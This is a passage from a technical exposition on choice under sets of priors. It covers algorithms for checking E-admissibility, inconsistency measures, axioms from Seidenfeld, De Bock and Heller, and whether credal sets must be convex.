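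Each difference vector v − w divides the region of priors into a part where v is better, a part where w is better, and a boundary where they tie. Together, the boundaries cut the region into cells. No comparison changes direction within a cell, so it is enough to test one prior from each. We can ignore the boundaries because a prior that satisfies finitely many strict inequalities still satisfies them after a small enough shift.

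We can find the cells by adding one boundary at a time and using linear programs to determine which existing cells it splits. With n states, M boundaries create at most

1 + M + C(M, 2) + … + C(M, n − 1)

cells, where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the M boundaries. For fixed n, this grows like the (n − 1)th power of M. Twenty rejected options with 3 candidates each have 60 boundaries.

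| Number of states | Maximum number of cells |
|---|---|
| 2 | 61 |
| 3 | 1,831 |
| 4 | 36,051 |
| 5 | 523,686 |
| 10 | about 17.8 billion |

With three states, using the cells reduces the number of cases from 3.5 billion to fewer than 2,000. With ten states, there may be more cells than selections, so the original algorithm has fewer cases to check in the worst case.

### Credal sets defined by linear constraints

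If each judgement compares only two options, or limits a single expected value, the credal set is convex and there are no selections to go through.

For such sets, Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, solve one linear program for each option, which combines the constraints on the priors with the requirement that the option be best. Some earlier methods instead listed all the corners of the credal set, and with m states there can be as many as m! corners (3,628,800 for ten states). With one program per option, a menu of 100 options needs 100 programs. Maximality may need up to 9,900 smaller programs, because it compares options in pairs. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, trace the basic idea for E-admissibility to earlier work by Henry Kyburg and Michael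 Pittarelli, who did not focus on how much computation it takes.

Sequential decisions can make the constraints nonlinear. If a strategy pays 1 when two independent events with probabilities p and q both happen or both fail, its expected utility is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For each strategy, Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, solve one program that contains such products. Their solver replaces every product with a new unknown, which gives a linear program, and then divides the ranges of the probabilities into smaller pieces until the new unknowns are close to the products they replaced. They report that methods of this kind can handle problems with hundreds of variables.

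An example from Kikuti and colleagues shows that the constraints need care. An oil prospector can drill for $70,000, and can first pay $10,000 for a seismic sounding. They list three strategies as E-admissible: drilling without a sounding, drilling after a sounding unless it finds no structure, and drilling after a sounding whatever it finds. But no prior makes the last strategy best, because it leads to the same drilling as the first and costs $10,000 more in every state. The program probably treated the chances of oil with and without a sounding as unrelated unknowns.

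The 2010 paper gives conditions under which the products are unnecessary. If the limits at each chance event are separate from those at the others, we can use the probabilities of whole sequences of events as the unknowns. The constraint α ≤ P(A given B) ≤ β then becomes the linear constraint αP(B) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ βP(B).

### Shrinking the record

When rejections do involve several candidates, it helps to remove redundant comparisons first. Decadt and colleagues developed several ways to do this in their 2020 paper. Their axioms there don't mention priors. As Decadt and colleagues explain, they require only that a set of preference orders could have produced the choices, where each order is unaffected by adding the same vector to two options or multiplying both by the same positive number. But two of their simplifications also work for priors:

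- If a rejected option has difference vectors u and v, and u is at most a non-negative multiple of v in every state, we can drop u. Any prior that gives u a positive expected value gives v one too.
- We can drop a rejected option altogether if the other rejections already imply it. This is the case if, for every selection from the others, some non-negative combination of the selected vectors (with weights that aren't all zero) is no greater in any state than one of the option's own difference vectors, or than zero.

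In the farm example, the difference vectors are (4, −2) and (2, −1) for the first rejected option, (7, −4) and (5, −3) for the second, and (−7, 7) for the third. We can drop (4, −2) because it is twice (2, −1), and (5, −3) because it is below 5/7 of (7, −4). A quarter of (7, −4) is (1.75, −1), which is below (2, −1), so the first rejection follows from the second and we can drop it too. Only (7, −4) and (−7, 7) remain, so we solve one linear program instead of four.

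In a larger example, a snooker expert rejects eight bets from three menus. The states are a 2–0 win for the first player, a 1–1 draw and a 2–0 win for the second player. There are 16 selections at first. After the simplifications, (3, −5, 0) must have positive expected value, as must either (−6, 1, 1) or (−2, 2, −8). A certificate rules out (−2, 2, −8), because (3, −5, 0) + 2(−2, 2, −8) = (−1, −1, −16), which is negative in every state. So P* contains the priors with p₁ < 1/7 and p₂ < 0.6p₁. When a betting site then offers ten new bets, the expert's earlier choices rule out all but three under both the 2020 axioms and E-admissibility.

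Decadt and colleagues leave measuring running times to future work, so it is less clear how much time these steps save on realistic records.

### Strict inequalities on a computer

Linear programming software usually satisfies inequalities only up to a small tolerance, so strict inequalities such as p·d > 0 need special handling. The 2022 algorithm rescales them. A simpler method replaces p·d > 0 with p·d ≥ ε for some tiny positive ε, but Decadt and colleagues point out that this approximation can give the wrong answer.

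For example, suppose two strict comparisons have the difference vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1.002). They are consistent, but only for priors with p₁ between 0.5 and about 0.5005, and no prior gives both vectors an expected value above 1/2001. If we require both expected values to be at least ε = 0.001, the solver will find no solution. The rescaled constraints instead require each vector's product with x to be at least 1. The solver then finds x = (1001, 1000), and dividing by 2001 gives a suitable prior.

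Rescaling removes the error from ε but not the error from rounding. For example, the comparisons (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are inconsistent because they add up to zero. If rounding changes the last entry to 1.000000001, the rescaled system has a solution with entries of about two billion. Very large entries in a solution are a warning that the result may depend on rounding.

We can settle such cases with exact fractions. A fast solver finds a corner in ordinary arithmetic and identifies the constraints that hold there with equality. We then solve those equations in fractions and check the remaining constraints. In the consistent example, the equations are x₁ − x₂ = 1 and −x₁ + 1.002x₂ = 1, and their exact solution is (1001, 1000). If the check fails, the simplex method can continue in fractions, which is slower because the numerators and denominators can become very long. The same procedure works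 for a certificate.

Exact arithmetic can't correct errors in the utilities themselves. If each utility may be wrong by up to η, the difference between two utilities may be wrong by up to 2η. A prior that satisfies every strict comparison by more than 2η therefore still satisfies them all under the true utilities. In the example, the largest possible margin is 1/2001, so the result is guaranteed only for errors below about 0.00025.

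### Measuring the distance from consistency

A single careless pick can exclude every prior, even if thousands of other picks fit one perfectly. It is therefore useful to know how badly a record fails. For each menu m, let uₘ be the agent's pick and introduce a slack eₘ ≥ 0. Then solve this linear program:

minimise e₁ + … + e_M, subject to p·(uₘ − b) + eₘ ≥ 0 for every rival b in every menu m, where p is a prior.

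For a given p, the smallest allowed eₘ is the expected utility that the agent gave up by not taking the best option in menu m. The program finds the prior that minimizes the total of these losses. This minimum is zero exactly when a single prior explains all the picks.

The dual program assigns non-negative weights to the accepted exchanges, with a total of at most 1 in each menu, to maximise the amount L that the weighted exchanges lose in every state. The smallest total slack equals the largest L, by the same minimax argument that proves Pearce's lemma. The smallest total slack is therefore the largest sure loss that an opponent can inflict by reversing the agent's picks, if the opponent may use each menu only once.

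When (1, −2) and (−2, 1) are each picked over (0, 0), the slacks are the positive parts of 2 − 3p₁ and 3p₁ − 1, respectively.

| p₁ | Slack for (1, −2) | Slack for (−2, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The minimum is 1, and every prior with p₁ from 1/3 to 2/3 achieves it. The dual solution puts a weight of 1 on each exchange, which is the earlier certificate for these picks, with its sure loss of 1. We can't determine from the program which pick was the mistake, because the slack can fall entirely on either one or be divided between them. If the agent had taken (1, −2) ten times and (−2, 1) once, the minimum would still be 1, but only p₁ = 2/3 would achieve it, and all the slack would fall on the single pick of (−2, 1).

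Total slack depends on the units of utility and tends to increase with the length of the record. To compare two agents, we can divide it by the number of menus and by the range of utilities on offer. (Efficiency indices for market data serve a similar purpose when the utilities are unknown.)

Another measure comes from minimising the largest slack instead of the total. For the two gambles, the minimum is 0.5, at the even prior, so that prior alone would explain an agent who ignores differences in expected utility of up to 0.5. This measure is sensitive to a single large mistake, whereas total slack also counts many small ones.

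One might prefer to count mistakes and find the smallest number of picks whose removal makes the record consistent. For the two gambles the number is 1, but in general this problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Use the states Tᵢ and Fᵢ again, and let the agent make these picks:

- for each i, a ticket on Tᵢ over a sure 1/k, and a ticket on Fᵢ over a sure 1/k
- for each i, a sure 1/k over a ticket on "Tᵢ or Fᵢ", in k + 1 separate menus
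- for each clause, a ticket on its three corresponding states over a sure 1/k, in k + 1 separate menus

The first two kinds of pick conflict for every i, so we must remove at least k picks. If removing exactly k is enough, we can't have removed any of the repeated picks, so one ticket remains from each pair and its state has probability 1/k. The picks for the clauses then require at least one such state in every clause, which gives a solution to the 3-SAT instance. Conversely, we can use any solution to choose which k tickets to remove.

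Rejections need one more adjustment, because a total slack of zero shows only that the weak versions of the inequalities have a solution. In Ellsberg's problem, the even prior makes the two urns equally good for both bets, so the slack is zero even though no prior explains why the person rejects urn B both times. We can require each rejected option to be worse by at least δ, a difference we consider noticeable. The smallest total slack is then 2δ, which falls to zero as δ does. An otherwise indifferent person could therefore have made these choices because of an arbitrarily small preference for urn A.

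## Which axioms are equivalent to choice by a set of priors?

A computer can check the choices from a thousand menus, but a complete choice function specifies what is chosen from every finite menu, and there are infinitely many. The criterion based on P*, the set of priors under which no rejected option is best, still applies because its proof does not depend on the number of menus. However, this criterion refers to priors, while axioms are conditions on the choices alone. A representation theorem states that a choice function satisfies certain axioms exactly when some credal set produces it.

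### The axioms of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane

Seidenfeld and colleagues work with horse lotteries, which assign a lottery over prizes to each state. With only two prizes, worth 1 and 0, a horse lottery is an option whose utilities lie between 0 and 1.

The set R(A) consists of the options that the agent rejects from A. The relation A ◁ B means that the agent rejects every option in A from the combined menu A ∪ B. The menu αA + (1 − α)c is formed by mixing each option in A with c, giving c the weight 1 − α.

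| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | If A ⊆ R(B) and B ⊆ D, then A ⊆ R(D) | Adding options to a menu can't make a rejected option acceptable |
| Deleting | If A ⊆ R(B) and D ⊆ A, then A∖D ⊆ R(B∖D) | Deleting rejected options can't make another rejected option acceptable |
| Independence | A ◁ B exactly when αA + (1 − α)c ◁ αB + (1 − α)c, for 0 < α ≤ 1 | Mixing everything with the same option changes nothing |
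| Mixtures | If a ∈ A, B consists of A and mixtures of its options, and a ∈ R(B), then a ∈ R(A) | An option that the agent rejects when mixtures are available is also rejected without them |
| Continuity | Suppose Aₖ approaches A, Bₖ approaches B, and Bₖ ◁ Aₖ for every k. If A ◁ D, then B ◁ D. If D ◁ B, then D ◁ A | A strict comparison can weaken to a tie in the limit, but it can't reverse |
| Dominance | Suppose b is at least as good as a in every state, and c is a third option. If b ∈ A and c ∈ R(A ∪ {a}), then c ∈ R(A). If a ∈ A and c ∈ R(A), then c is still rejected when b replaces a | Removing an option that is no better than another on the menu, or improving an option, can't rescue a rejected rival |

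Seidenfeld and colleagues state the mixture axiom for the infinite menu that contains all mixtures. The table uses the version for finite menus from *Lexicographic Choice Functions* (Van Camp, De Cooman and Miranda, 2017).

Every choice function that comes from a credal set satisfies these axioms. For such a function, A ◁ B means that under every prior in the set, the best option in B has higher expected utility than every option in A. Adding options can't make an inferior option best, and deleting options that are never best leaves the best ones in place. Mixing everything with c multiplies all differences in expected utility by α. A mixture is never better than its best component, so if a mixture is better than an option under some prior, one of its components is too. For continuity, if the best of Aₖ is better than the best of Bₖ for every k, the best of A is at least as good as the best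 of B. Another strict comparison, with D, then makes the conclusion strict. Dominance holds because raising an option's utilities can't lower its expected utility.

Gamma-maximin, a rival rule, violates independence. Suppose the probability that player 2 wins the tennis match, p₂, can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Gamma-maximin then rejects f = (0, 1) in favour of h = (0.4, 0.4), because the lowest expected utility is 0.25 for f and 0.4 for h. If we mix both equally with g = (1, 0), f becomes (0.5, 0.5) and h becomes (0.7, 0.2). The lowest expected utilities are now 0.5 and 0.325, so the choice reverses. Maximality, another rival rule, violates the mixture axiom, since it accepts h from {f, g, h} but rejects it once a coin toss between f and g is added to the menu.

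### Almost state-independent utilities

Proving that the axioms are sufficient is harder. Suppose the agent accepts *a* from *A*. If no prior made *a* best in *A*, then by Pearce's lemma some mixture of the other options in *A* would be better than *a* in every state. The other axioms imply that the agent would reject *a* if this mixture were on the menu, and the mixture axiom would then require the agent to reject *a* from *A*. But the agent accepts *a*, so some prior makes it best in *A*.

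But a prior in the credal set also has to fit every other menu, because the agent must accept any option that the prior makes best there. For each accepted option, Seidenfeld and colleagues define a "target set" of candidate priors and prove that it is convex and non-empty. If the target set contains one of its boundary points, they can use that point as the prior; otherwise, there may be no suitable prior.

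In that case, they may need utilities that depend on the state. Suppose a third prize, r, is worth more than the worst prize and less than the best. If r is an umbrella, it may be worth more in the rain than in the sun. The theorem guarantees a set of pairs, each consisting of a prior and a utility function, but it does not guarantee that r has the same utility in every state. The utilities are only "almost state-independent", meaning that for every ε > 0, the set contains a pair for which the utility of r differs by at most ε between states, ignoring some states with a total probability of at most ε.

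To show how this happens, Seidenfeld and colleagues start with a choice function that comes from finitely many priors and add strict preferences that exclude those priors. The axioms still hold, but the pairs that represent the new choice function lie close to the excluded ones and give r slightly different utilities in different states. State-independent utilities are enough if every target set contains one of its boundary points. Seidenfeld and colleagues leave to future work the search for axioms that avoid state-dependent utilities altogether.

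### Rejections as exchanges

De Bock starts with options that are already lists of utilities, so no prize can change its value from one state to another. He also derives most of his axioms from an interpretation of rejection. Under this interpretation, an agent who rejects u from a menu is convinced that some other option v on the menu is better. The exchange v − u is then strictly desirable, meaning that the agent would still want to make it after paying some positive fee. The agent need not know which option is better or how large the fee could be.

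On this interpretation, only the differences between options matter. The choice function must therefore be translation invariant:

u ∈ C(A) exactly when 0 ∈ C(A − u),

where A − u is the menu A with u subtracted from every option. Gamma-maximin fails here too. It rejects f from {f, h}, but if we subtract f from both options, we get (0, 0) and (0.4, −0.6). Gamma-maximin now accepts (0, 0), because the lowest expected utility of the other option is −0.35.

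Translation invariance lets us describe the whole choice function by a collection K of finite sets. A set A belongs to K if the agent rejects 0 from A ∪ {0}, which means that at least one member of A is strictly desirable. De Bock calls K coherent if it satisfies five rules:

- If A is in K, then A without 0 is also in K.
- The set {0} is not in K.
- If u is positive in every state, {u} is in K.
- Suppose A and B are in K. For each pair of an a from A and a b from B, choose two non-negative weights that aren't both zero, and add a and b with these weights. The set of all these sums is in K.
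- If A is in K, so is every finite set that includes A.

The rule about sums lets us reason without knowing which exchange is desirable. Whichever members of A and B are desirable, their weighted sum is desirable too, and we can choose different weights for different pairs. For example, suppose the bettor rejects h from {f, g, h} and rejects f from {f, h}. Then K contains {f − h, g − h} and {h − f}. Adding f − h to h − f gives 0, and giving h − f a weight of zero leaves g − h as it is. So {0, g − h} is in K, and by the rule about 0, so is {g − h}. The bettor must therefore reject h from {g, h}, because something on the first menu beats h and it isn't f, so it must be g.

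The adding axiom of 2010 corresponds to the rule about larger sets. *Interpreting, Axiomatising and Representing Coherent Choice Functions in Terms of Desirability* (De Bock and De Cooman, 2019) shows that the deleting axiom also follows from coherence. It proves that a choice function is translation invariant and coherent exactly when it comes from a set of strict preference orders that each respect addition and positive scaling. The agent accepts an option if at least one of the orders ranks nothing on the menu above it. This resembles E-admissibility, but the orders need not come from probabilities and may leave many pairs of options unranked.

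### What infinite data add

If an infinite record contains only picks, testing it for a single prior requires no new condition. Each pick gives weak inequalities on the prior, and the set of all priors is closed and bounded. So if every finite part of the record fits some prior, the whole record fits one.

Strict inequalities are different. Suppose there are two states and an agent strictly prefers each of these options to (0, 0):

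- (0, 1)
- (1/k, −1), for every k = 1, 2, 3, …

The preference for (0, 1) requires p₂ > 0, and the others require p₁/k > p₂ for every k. Setting p₂ = 1/102 satisfies the conditions for k = 1 to 100, and a smaller p₂ works for any longer finite list. But no positive p₂ is below p₁/k for every k, so no prior fits the whole record.

The 2010 continuity axiom rules out this record. The menus {(1/k, −1)} approach {(0, −1)} as k grows, and {(0, 0)} ◁ {(1/k, −1)} for every k. By independence, an agent who prefers (0, 1) to (0, 0) also prefers (0, 0) to (0, −1), so {(0, −1)} ◁ {(0, 0)}. The continuity axiom then implies {(0, 0)} ◁ {(0, 0)}, which would require the agent to reject the only option on the menu.

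De Bock excludes the record with an Archimedean condition, which follows from the idea that a strictly desirable exchange is worth some positive fee. Suppose the agent would pay 0.01 for (0, 1), leaving (−0.01, 0.99). The agent would also pay some fee ε for (1/200, −1), leaving (0.005 − ε, −1 − ε). Together these give (−0.005 − ε, −0.01 − ε), a sure loss. If the fee for (0, 1) were smaller, we could choose a larger k, so the agent's preferences lead to a sure loss whatever the fees are.

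The general condition has to deal with sets of exchanges. If A is in K, some member of A must remain desirable after a positive fee, but we may not know how large the fee is. De Bock therefore considers every way of assigning a positive fee to each set in K. For each assignment, we subtract the fees and use the rules of coherence to find out which other sets must contain a desirable exchange. The Archimedean condition says:

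**If a set must contain a desirable exchange under every assignment of fees, it belongs to K.**

In the example, every assignment leads to a contradiction, so K can't satisfy the condition.

### The unfair coin

De Bock and De Cooman had used a simpler condition in 2019: for every A in K, we can subtract some single positive fee from all its members and the resulting set is still in K. De Bock now calls this strong Archimedeanity. It requires the credal set to be closed, meaning that the set contains every prior its members approach. De Bock objects that this excludes a person who believes only that a coin is unfair. That person's credal set contains every prior except the even one, which its members approach, so the set isn't closed.

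Suppose this person can bet on heads, (1, 0), bet on tails, (0, 1), or take a sure 0.5. The person rejects the sure payment, because under every prior in the credal set one of the bets is worth more than 0.5. But if each bet carries a fee of 0.01, the sure payment becomes acceptable, because if the probability of heads is 0.505, the better bet is worth only 0.495 after the fee. Any other fee, however small, has the same effect, because the credal set includes priors with even smaller biases.

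No closed credal set could produce the same choices. Such a set would have to exclude the even prior, and therefore every prior within some distance of it. Someone with this set would still reject the sure payment after a small enough increase, but the person who thinks the bias could be tiny would accept the increased payment.

The weaker condition allows such a person. For each possible bias, some fee leaves one of the bets desirable, but no single fee does so for every bias.

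De Bock admits that the Archimedean condition may be the least intuitive part of the system, and attributes this to the restriction to finite sets. If u is strictly desirable, the set of all options u − ε with ε > 0 contains a desirable option. If K could contain infinite sets, we could simply require it to contain this one.

### From lower expectations to priors

De Bock calls a choice function Archimedean if it is translation invariant and its K is coherent and satisfies the Archimedean condition. These choice functions don't yet correspond to E-admissibility. They correspond to sets of lower expectations. A lower expectation L gives each option its lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The agent accepts u if, for at least one L in the set, L(v − u) ≤ 0 for every rival v. (Gamma-maximin compares L(v) with L(u), whereas this rule applies L to the difference.)

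If each L comes from a single prior, the rule is E-admissibility. Maximality is another special case, because for each of a maximal option's finitely many rivals there is a prior under which the option does at least as well as that rival. The lower expectation over these priors makes the option acceptable.

To get E-admissibility, De Bock adds a mixing condition:

**If B is in K, and B consists of A and positive combinations of members of A, then A is in K.**

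In other words, if a combination of exchanges is desirable, at least one of them must be desirable by itself. De Bock and De Cooman remark that "unmixing" would be a better name for the axiom, because the agent's rejections still hold after mixtures are removed.

By Pearce's lemma, an option that is best under no prior is dominated by a mixture of the other options. Coherence requires the agent to reject the option when that mixture is on the menu, and mixing requires the agent to reject it even when the mixture isn't.

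The appendix to De Bock's paper explains why mixing leaves only priors. Suppose L is the lower expectation over the priors with p₂ from 0.25 to 0.75. For the bet f, L(f) = 0.25 and L(−f) = −0.75. An ordinary expectation would make these add up to 0, but here the sum is −0.5. This lets us construct two options:

- u₁ = f − 0.5 = (−0.5, 0.5), with L(u₁) = −0.25
- u₂ = 0.75 − f = (0.75, −0.25), with L(u₂) = 0

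Neither u₁ nor u₂ has a positive lower expectation, so an agent who uses L accepts (0, 0) from {(0, 0), u₁, u₂}. But u₁ + u₂ = (0.25, 0.25), which is positive in both states. The set {u₁, u₂, u₁ + u₂} is therefore in K by coherence, and {u₁, u₂} is then in K by mixing. This means the agent must reject (0, 0), a contradiction. The same construction works whenever L(a) + L(−a) is negative for some a. If the sum is zero for every a, L is an ordinary expectation and corresponds to a single prior.

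This proves the main part of De Bock's theorem on E-admissibility:

**A choice function is Archimedean and mixing exactly when it comes from E-admissibility with some non-empty set of priors.**

The set of priors need not be convex or closed. The theorem also holds for infinitely many states if the options are bounded and probabilities only have to be finitely additive.

For maximality, De Bock replaces mixing with binariness, which requires that an option be acceptable in a menu exactly when it is acceptable in a pairwise choice against each rival. De Bock proves that a choice function is Archimedean and binary exactly when it comes from maximality with some non-empty set of priors. The bettor who accepts h from {f, h} and from {g, h} but rejects it from {f, g, h} violates binariness.

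A choice function that is Archimedean, mixing and binary must come from a single prior. Under these conditions, E-admissibility and maximality give the same choices with the same credal set, and De Bock proves that they cannot do so if the set contains two different priors. His proof constructs a menu on which the choices differ. Suppose the set contains priors with p₂ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.6. On the menu {f, g, h} with h = (0.4, 0.4), h ties with f under the first prior and with g under the second. Maximality therefore accepts h, but E-admissibility rejects it for every credal set. For any other two priors, we can build a menu in the same way from a bet whose expected utility differs between them.

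### Lexicographic probabilities

An agent who violates the Archimedean condition can still have orderly preferences. A lexicographic probability system is a list of priors in order of importance. The agent compares options by expected utility under the first prior, uses the second only to break ties, and so on. Suppose the first prior is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). The agent then prefers (1/k, −1) to (0, 0) for every k, because its expected utility under the first prior is 1/k. The agent also prefers (0, 1) to (0, 0), because both have expected utility 0 under the first prior and (0, 1) has the higher expected utility under the second. So this system produces exactly the preferences that no single prior could explain.

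Lexicographic systems also handle the tennis match in which rain is possible. The options were f = (0, 1, 1), g = (1, 0, 1) and h = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and h was best only under the prior (0.5, 0.5, 0), where it tied with f and g. If (0, 0, 1) comes second in the list, f and g beat h in the tie-break. The agent gives rain zero probability in the first prior but still rejects h because of its lower payoff if it rains.

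Van Camp and colleagues require each state to have a positive probability somewhere on the list. This requirement goes with a stronger dominance rule, under which an option is desirable if it is negative in no state and positive in at least one. With finitely many states, they prove that a coherent binary choice function satisfies the mixture axiom exactly when a single lexicographic system represents it. Under the same dominance rule, De Bock and De Cooman show that every coherent mixing choice function comes from a set of such systems.

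The table shows what represents a translation-invariant, coherent choice function under each combination of conditions.

| Further conditions | Without the Archimedean condition | With the Archimedean condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | A set of strict preference orders | A set of lower expectations |
| Binary | One strict preference order | A set of priors, with maximality |
| Mixing | A set of lexicographic systems | A set of priors, with E-admissibility |
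| Binary and mixing | One lexicographic system | One prior |

Finite data can't tell us whether an agent has lexicographic probabilities. Suppose the priors on the agent's list are p, q and r. Dividing p + δq + δ²r by 1 + δ + δ² gives an ordinary prior. For any finite collection of options, this prior ranks them as the agent does, including ties, if δ is small enough. If a set of lexicographic systems explains a finite record, we can therefore replace each system with such a prior and get a set of priors that explains the record too. So a finite record can't reveal a violation of the Archimedean condition, though it can reveal a violation of mixing. Finite data also can't show whether a credal set is closed, because finitely many priors can explain any finite record that some credal set explains.

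### Justifiable choice in economics

Heller reached a similar result in a different way. Economists often assume the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if an agent accepts x when y is available, then the agent must also accept x whenever they accept y from a menu containing x. E-admissibility violates this axiom. With p₂ between 0.25 and 0.75, the bettor accepts both f and h from {f, h}, but accepts f and rejects h when g is also available.

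Heller replaces the weak axiom with the convex axiom of revealed non-inferiority. An option x is revealed inferior to y if the agent never chooses x when y is on the menu or is a mixture of options on it. The new axiom requires the agent to choose an option from a menu if it isn't revealed inferior to any of the menu's options or their mixtures. Heller keeps the other standard axioms of subjective expected utility and proves that there is then a unique convex set of priors such that the agent chooses an option exactly when it is best under at least one of them.

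This axiom is stronger than De Bock's mixing condition because it forces the credal set to be convex. Suppose the doctor who chooses between treatments T₁, T₂ and T₃ has a credal set containing only the two experts' priors. The doctor then rejects T₃, because T₁ or T₂ beats it under each prior. De Bock's axioms allow this, but Heller's axiom requires the doctor to accept T₃. T₃ is worth 0.55 to both experts, and no mixture of the treatments is worth more than that to both, so T₃ isn't revealed inferior to any mixture.

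In Heller's account, a detail that doesn't affect the payoffs, such as how the options are presented, can prompt the agent to justify a decision with a particular prior. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) gives axioms for agents who instead use a fixed preference to choose among the justifiable options. If such an agent rejects an option that this preference ranks at least as high as everything the agent selects, the agent must have considered it unjustifiable. Under Ridout's main axiom, adding such an option to the menu or removing it doesn't change the choice.

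## How precisely do choices reveal the set of priors?

If a choice function satisfies De Bock's axioms for E-admissibility, some credal set produces it. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no other credal set produces the same choices from every finite menu, so we can identify the agent's set if we know all those choices. For each prior, they construct a menu from which the agent's choice shows whether the prior belongs to the set.

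### A menu for each prior

The menu for the prior p = (1/4, 3/4) contains a sure 1/4, the option (1, 0) and the option (0, 1/3). The prior p is the only one under which all three are worth 1/4.

| Prior | Sure 1/4 | (1, 0) | (0, 1/3) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.90) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | (0, 1/3) |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | all three |
| (0.40, 0.60) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | (1, 0) |

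If a prior gives state 1 a probability above 1/4, (1, 0) beats the sure payment. If it gives state 1 less than 1/4, then state 2 has more than 3/4, and (0, 1/3) beats the sure payment. So the agent accepts the sure 1/4 only if p is in the credal set, and in that case the other two options are acceptable too. The same is true for every prior:

**A prior belongs to the credal set exactly when the agent accepts every option on that prior's menu.**

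The reason is clearer after subtracting 1/4 from each option, which turns the menu into (0, 0), (3/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 1/12). The second option is now equivalent to buying, for 1/4, a ticket that pays 1 in state 1, and the third to selling a third of a ticket at the same price. Doing nothing is best only if the probability of state 1 is exactly 1/4.

For n states, let m be the smallest positive probability that p gives to any state. The menu contains a sure m and one option for each state j:

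- If pⱼ > 0, the option pays m/pⱼ in state j and 0 elsewhere.
- If pⱼ = 0, the option pays 1 in state j and m elsewhere.

Every option is worth m under p. Any other prior gives some state a higher probability than p does, since both add up to 1, and the option for that state is then worth more than m. (If p gives one state probability 1, then m = 1 and nothing beats the sure payment. In that case the agent accepts the option that pays only in that state exactly when p is in the set.)

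If two credal sets differ, one contains a prior that the other lacks, and the two sets lead to different choices from that prior's menu. This holds even if the sets are not convex, closed or connected. For example, suppose one person believes only that a coin is unfair, and another person's set also contains the even prior. Only the second person accepts the sure 0.5 from the even prior's menu.

In practice, such menus work only if the agent notices very small differences. If the credal set contains (0.26, 0.74) but not (0.25, 0.75), the sure 1/4 falls short of the best option by only 0.01 under (0.26, 0.74). An agent who ignores such differences will seem to have a prior that isn't in the set.

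### What pairwise choices miss

Choices between two options can't always distinguish one credal set from another. Suppose one bettor's set contains only the priors with p₂ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.7, and another's also contains every prior between them. Each bettor rejects b in favour of a if p·(a − b) is positive for every prior in the bettor's set. This expression is linear in p, so if it is positive at p₂ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.7, it is positive everywhere in between. The two bettors therefore make the same choice from every pair.

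The same argument applies to any credal set and its convex hull, which contains all the weighted averages of the set's members. Pairwise choices therefore reveal at most the hull.

A third option can separate the two bettors. Offered f = (0, 1), g = (1, 0) and a sure 0.5, the first bettor rejects the sure payment and the second accepts it. The better of the two bets is worth 0.7 under both of the first bettor's priors but 0.5 under the second bettor's even prior. The linearity of expected value doesn't prevent this, because f is the better bet under one of the first bettor's priors and g under the other.

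Seidenfeld and colleagues call the sure 0.5 a "second best" option and contrast it with a sure 0.4, which Levi had called "second worst". The second bettor treats the two payments alike in pairwise choices. If the choice is between either payment and one of f or g, the bettor accepts both options. But when f and g are both available, the bettor accepts 0.5 and rejects 0.4.

The choices of an agent who follows maximality never reveal more than the convex hull of the set of priors, even on large menus, because an option is acceptable under maximality exactly when it is acceptable in a pairwise choice against each alternative. Gamma-maximin has the same limitation, since the lowest expected utility over a set is also the lowest over its hull. Requiring credal sets to be convex therefore makes no difference to choices under these two rules, though it does under E-admissibility.

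### Two experts and the weather

The medical example of Seidenfeld and colleagues depends on this difference. Both experts reject T₃, the plan of paying for a weather report to choose between T₁ and T₂, but T₃ is the best plan under the average of their priors. The utilities and priors in each state show why.

| | Allergy, sunny | Allergy, cloudy | No allergy, sunny | No allergy, cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
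| T₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T₃ | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Expert 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Expert 2 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

For expert 1, T₃ uses the right treatment with probability 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.56, so it is worth 0.55 after the fee, compared with 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6 for T₁. Expert 2's figures are the same, with T₂ in place of T₁. Each expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the weather will select the treatment that expert prefers, so choosing T₃ instead of that treatment adds a fee and a 20% chance of getting the other one.

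Averaging the priors makes T₃ best only by lowering the better alternative to 0.5, since T₃ itself stays at 0.55. T₃ is also best under any average that gives each expert a weight between 0.25 and 0.75, and a convex credal set must contain all these averages.

The average also does not preserve the experts' agreement that the allergy is independent of the weather. An allergy and sunshine each have probability 0.5 under the average, but they occur together with probability 0.28 instead of 0.25. Sunshine then raises the probability of an allergy from 0.5 to 0.56, so the report seems worth paying for.

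There is a general formula for this effect. Suppose two events are independent under both of two priors, which give the first event probabilities a₁ and a₂ and the second event probabilities b₁ and b₂. If we average the priors with weights w and 1 − w, the probability that both events happen exceeds the product of their probabilities by

w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

In the medical example, this is 0.25 × (−0.2) × (−0.6) = 0.03. Averaging two priors preserves independence only if they assign the same probability to at least one of the events.

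The effect can be much larger. In an example from *Confidence, consensus and aggregation* (Hill, 2026), Laura and Ray consider whether a rise in interest rates will have a limited effect on the labour and real estate sectors. Laura's probabilities are 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for real estate, and Ray's are the reverse. Each gives a probability of 0.09 to a limited effect on both sectors, as independence requires. Averaging their probabilities with equal weights gives 0.5 for each sector but still 0.09 for both, where independence would now require 0.25.

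### Must credal sets be convex?

Levi requires credal sets to be convex. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013) explain in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* that he considers any weighted average of conflicting priors a permissible way to resolve the conflict. On this view, a doctor who hasn't decided between two experts' priors should also keep the weighted averages of them open.

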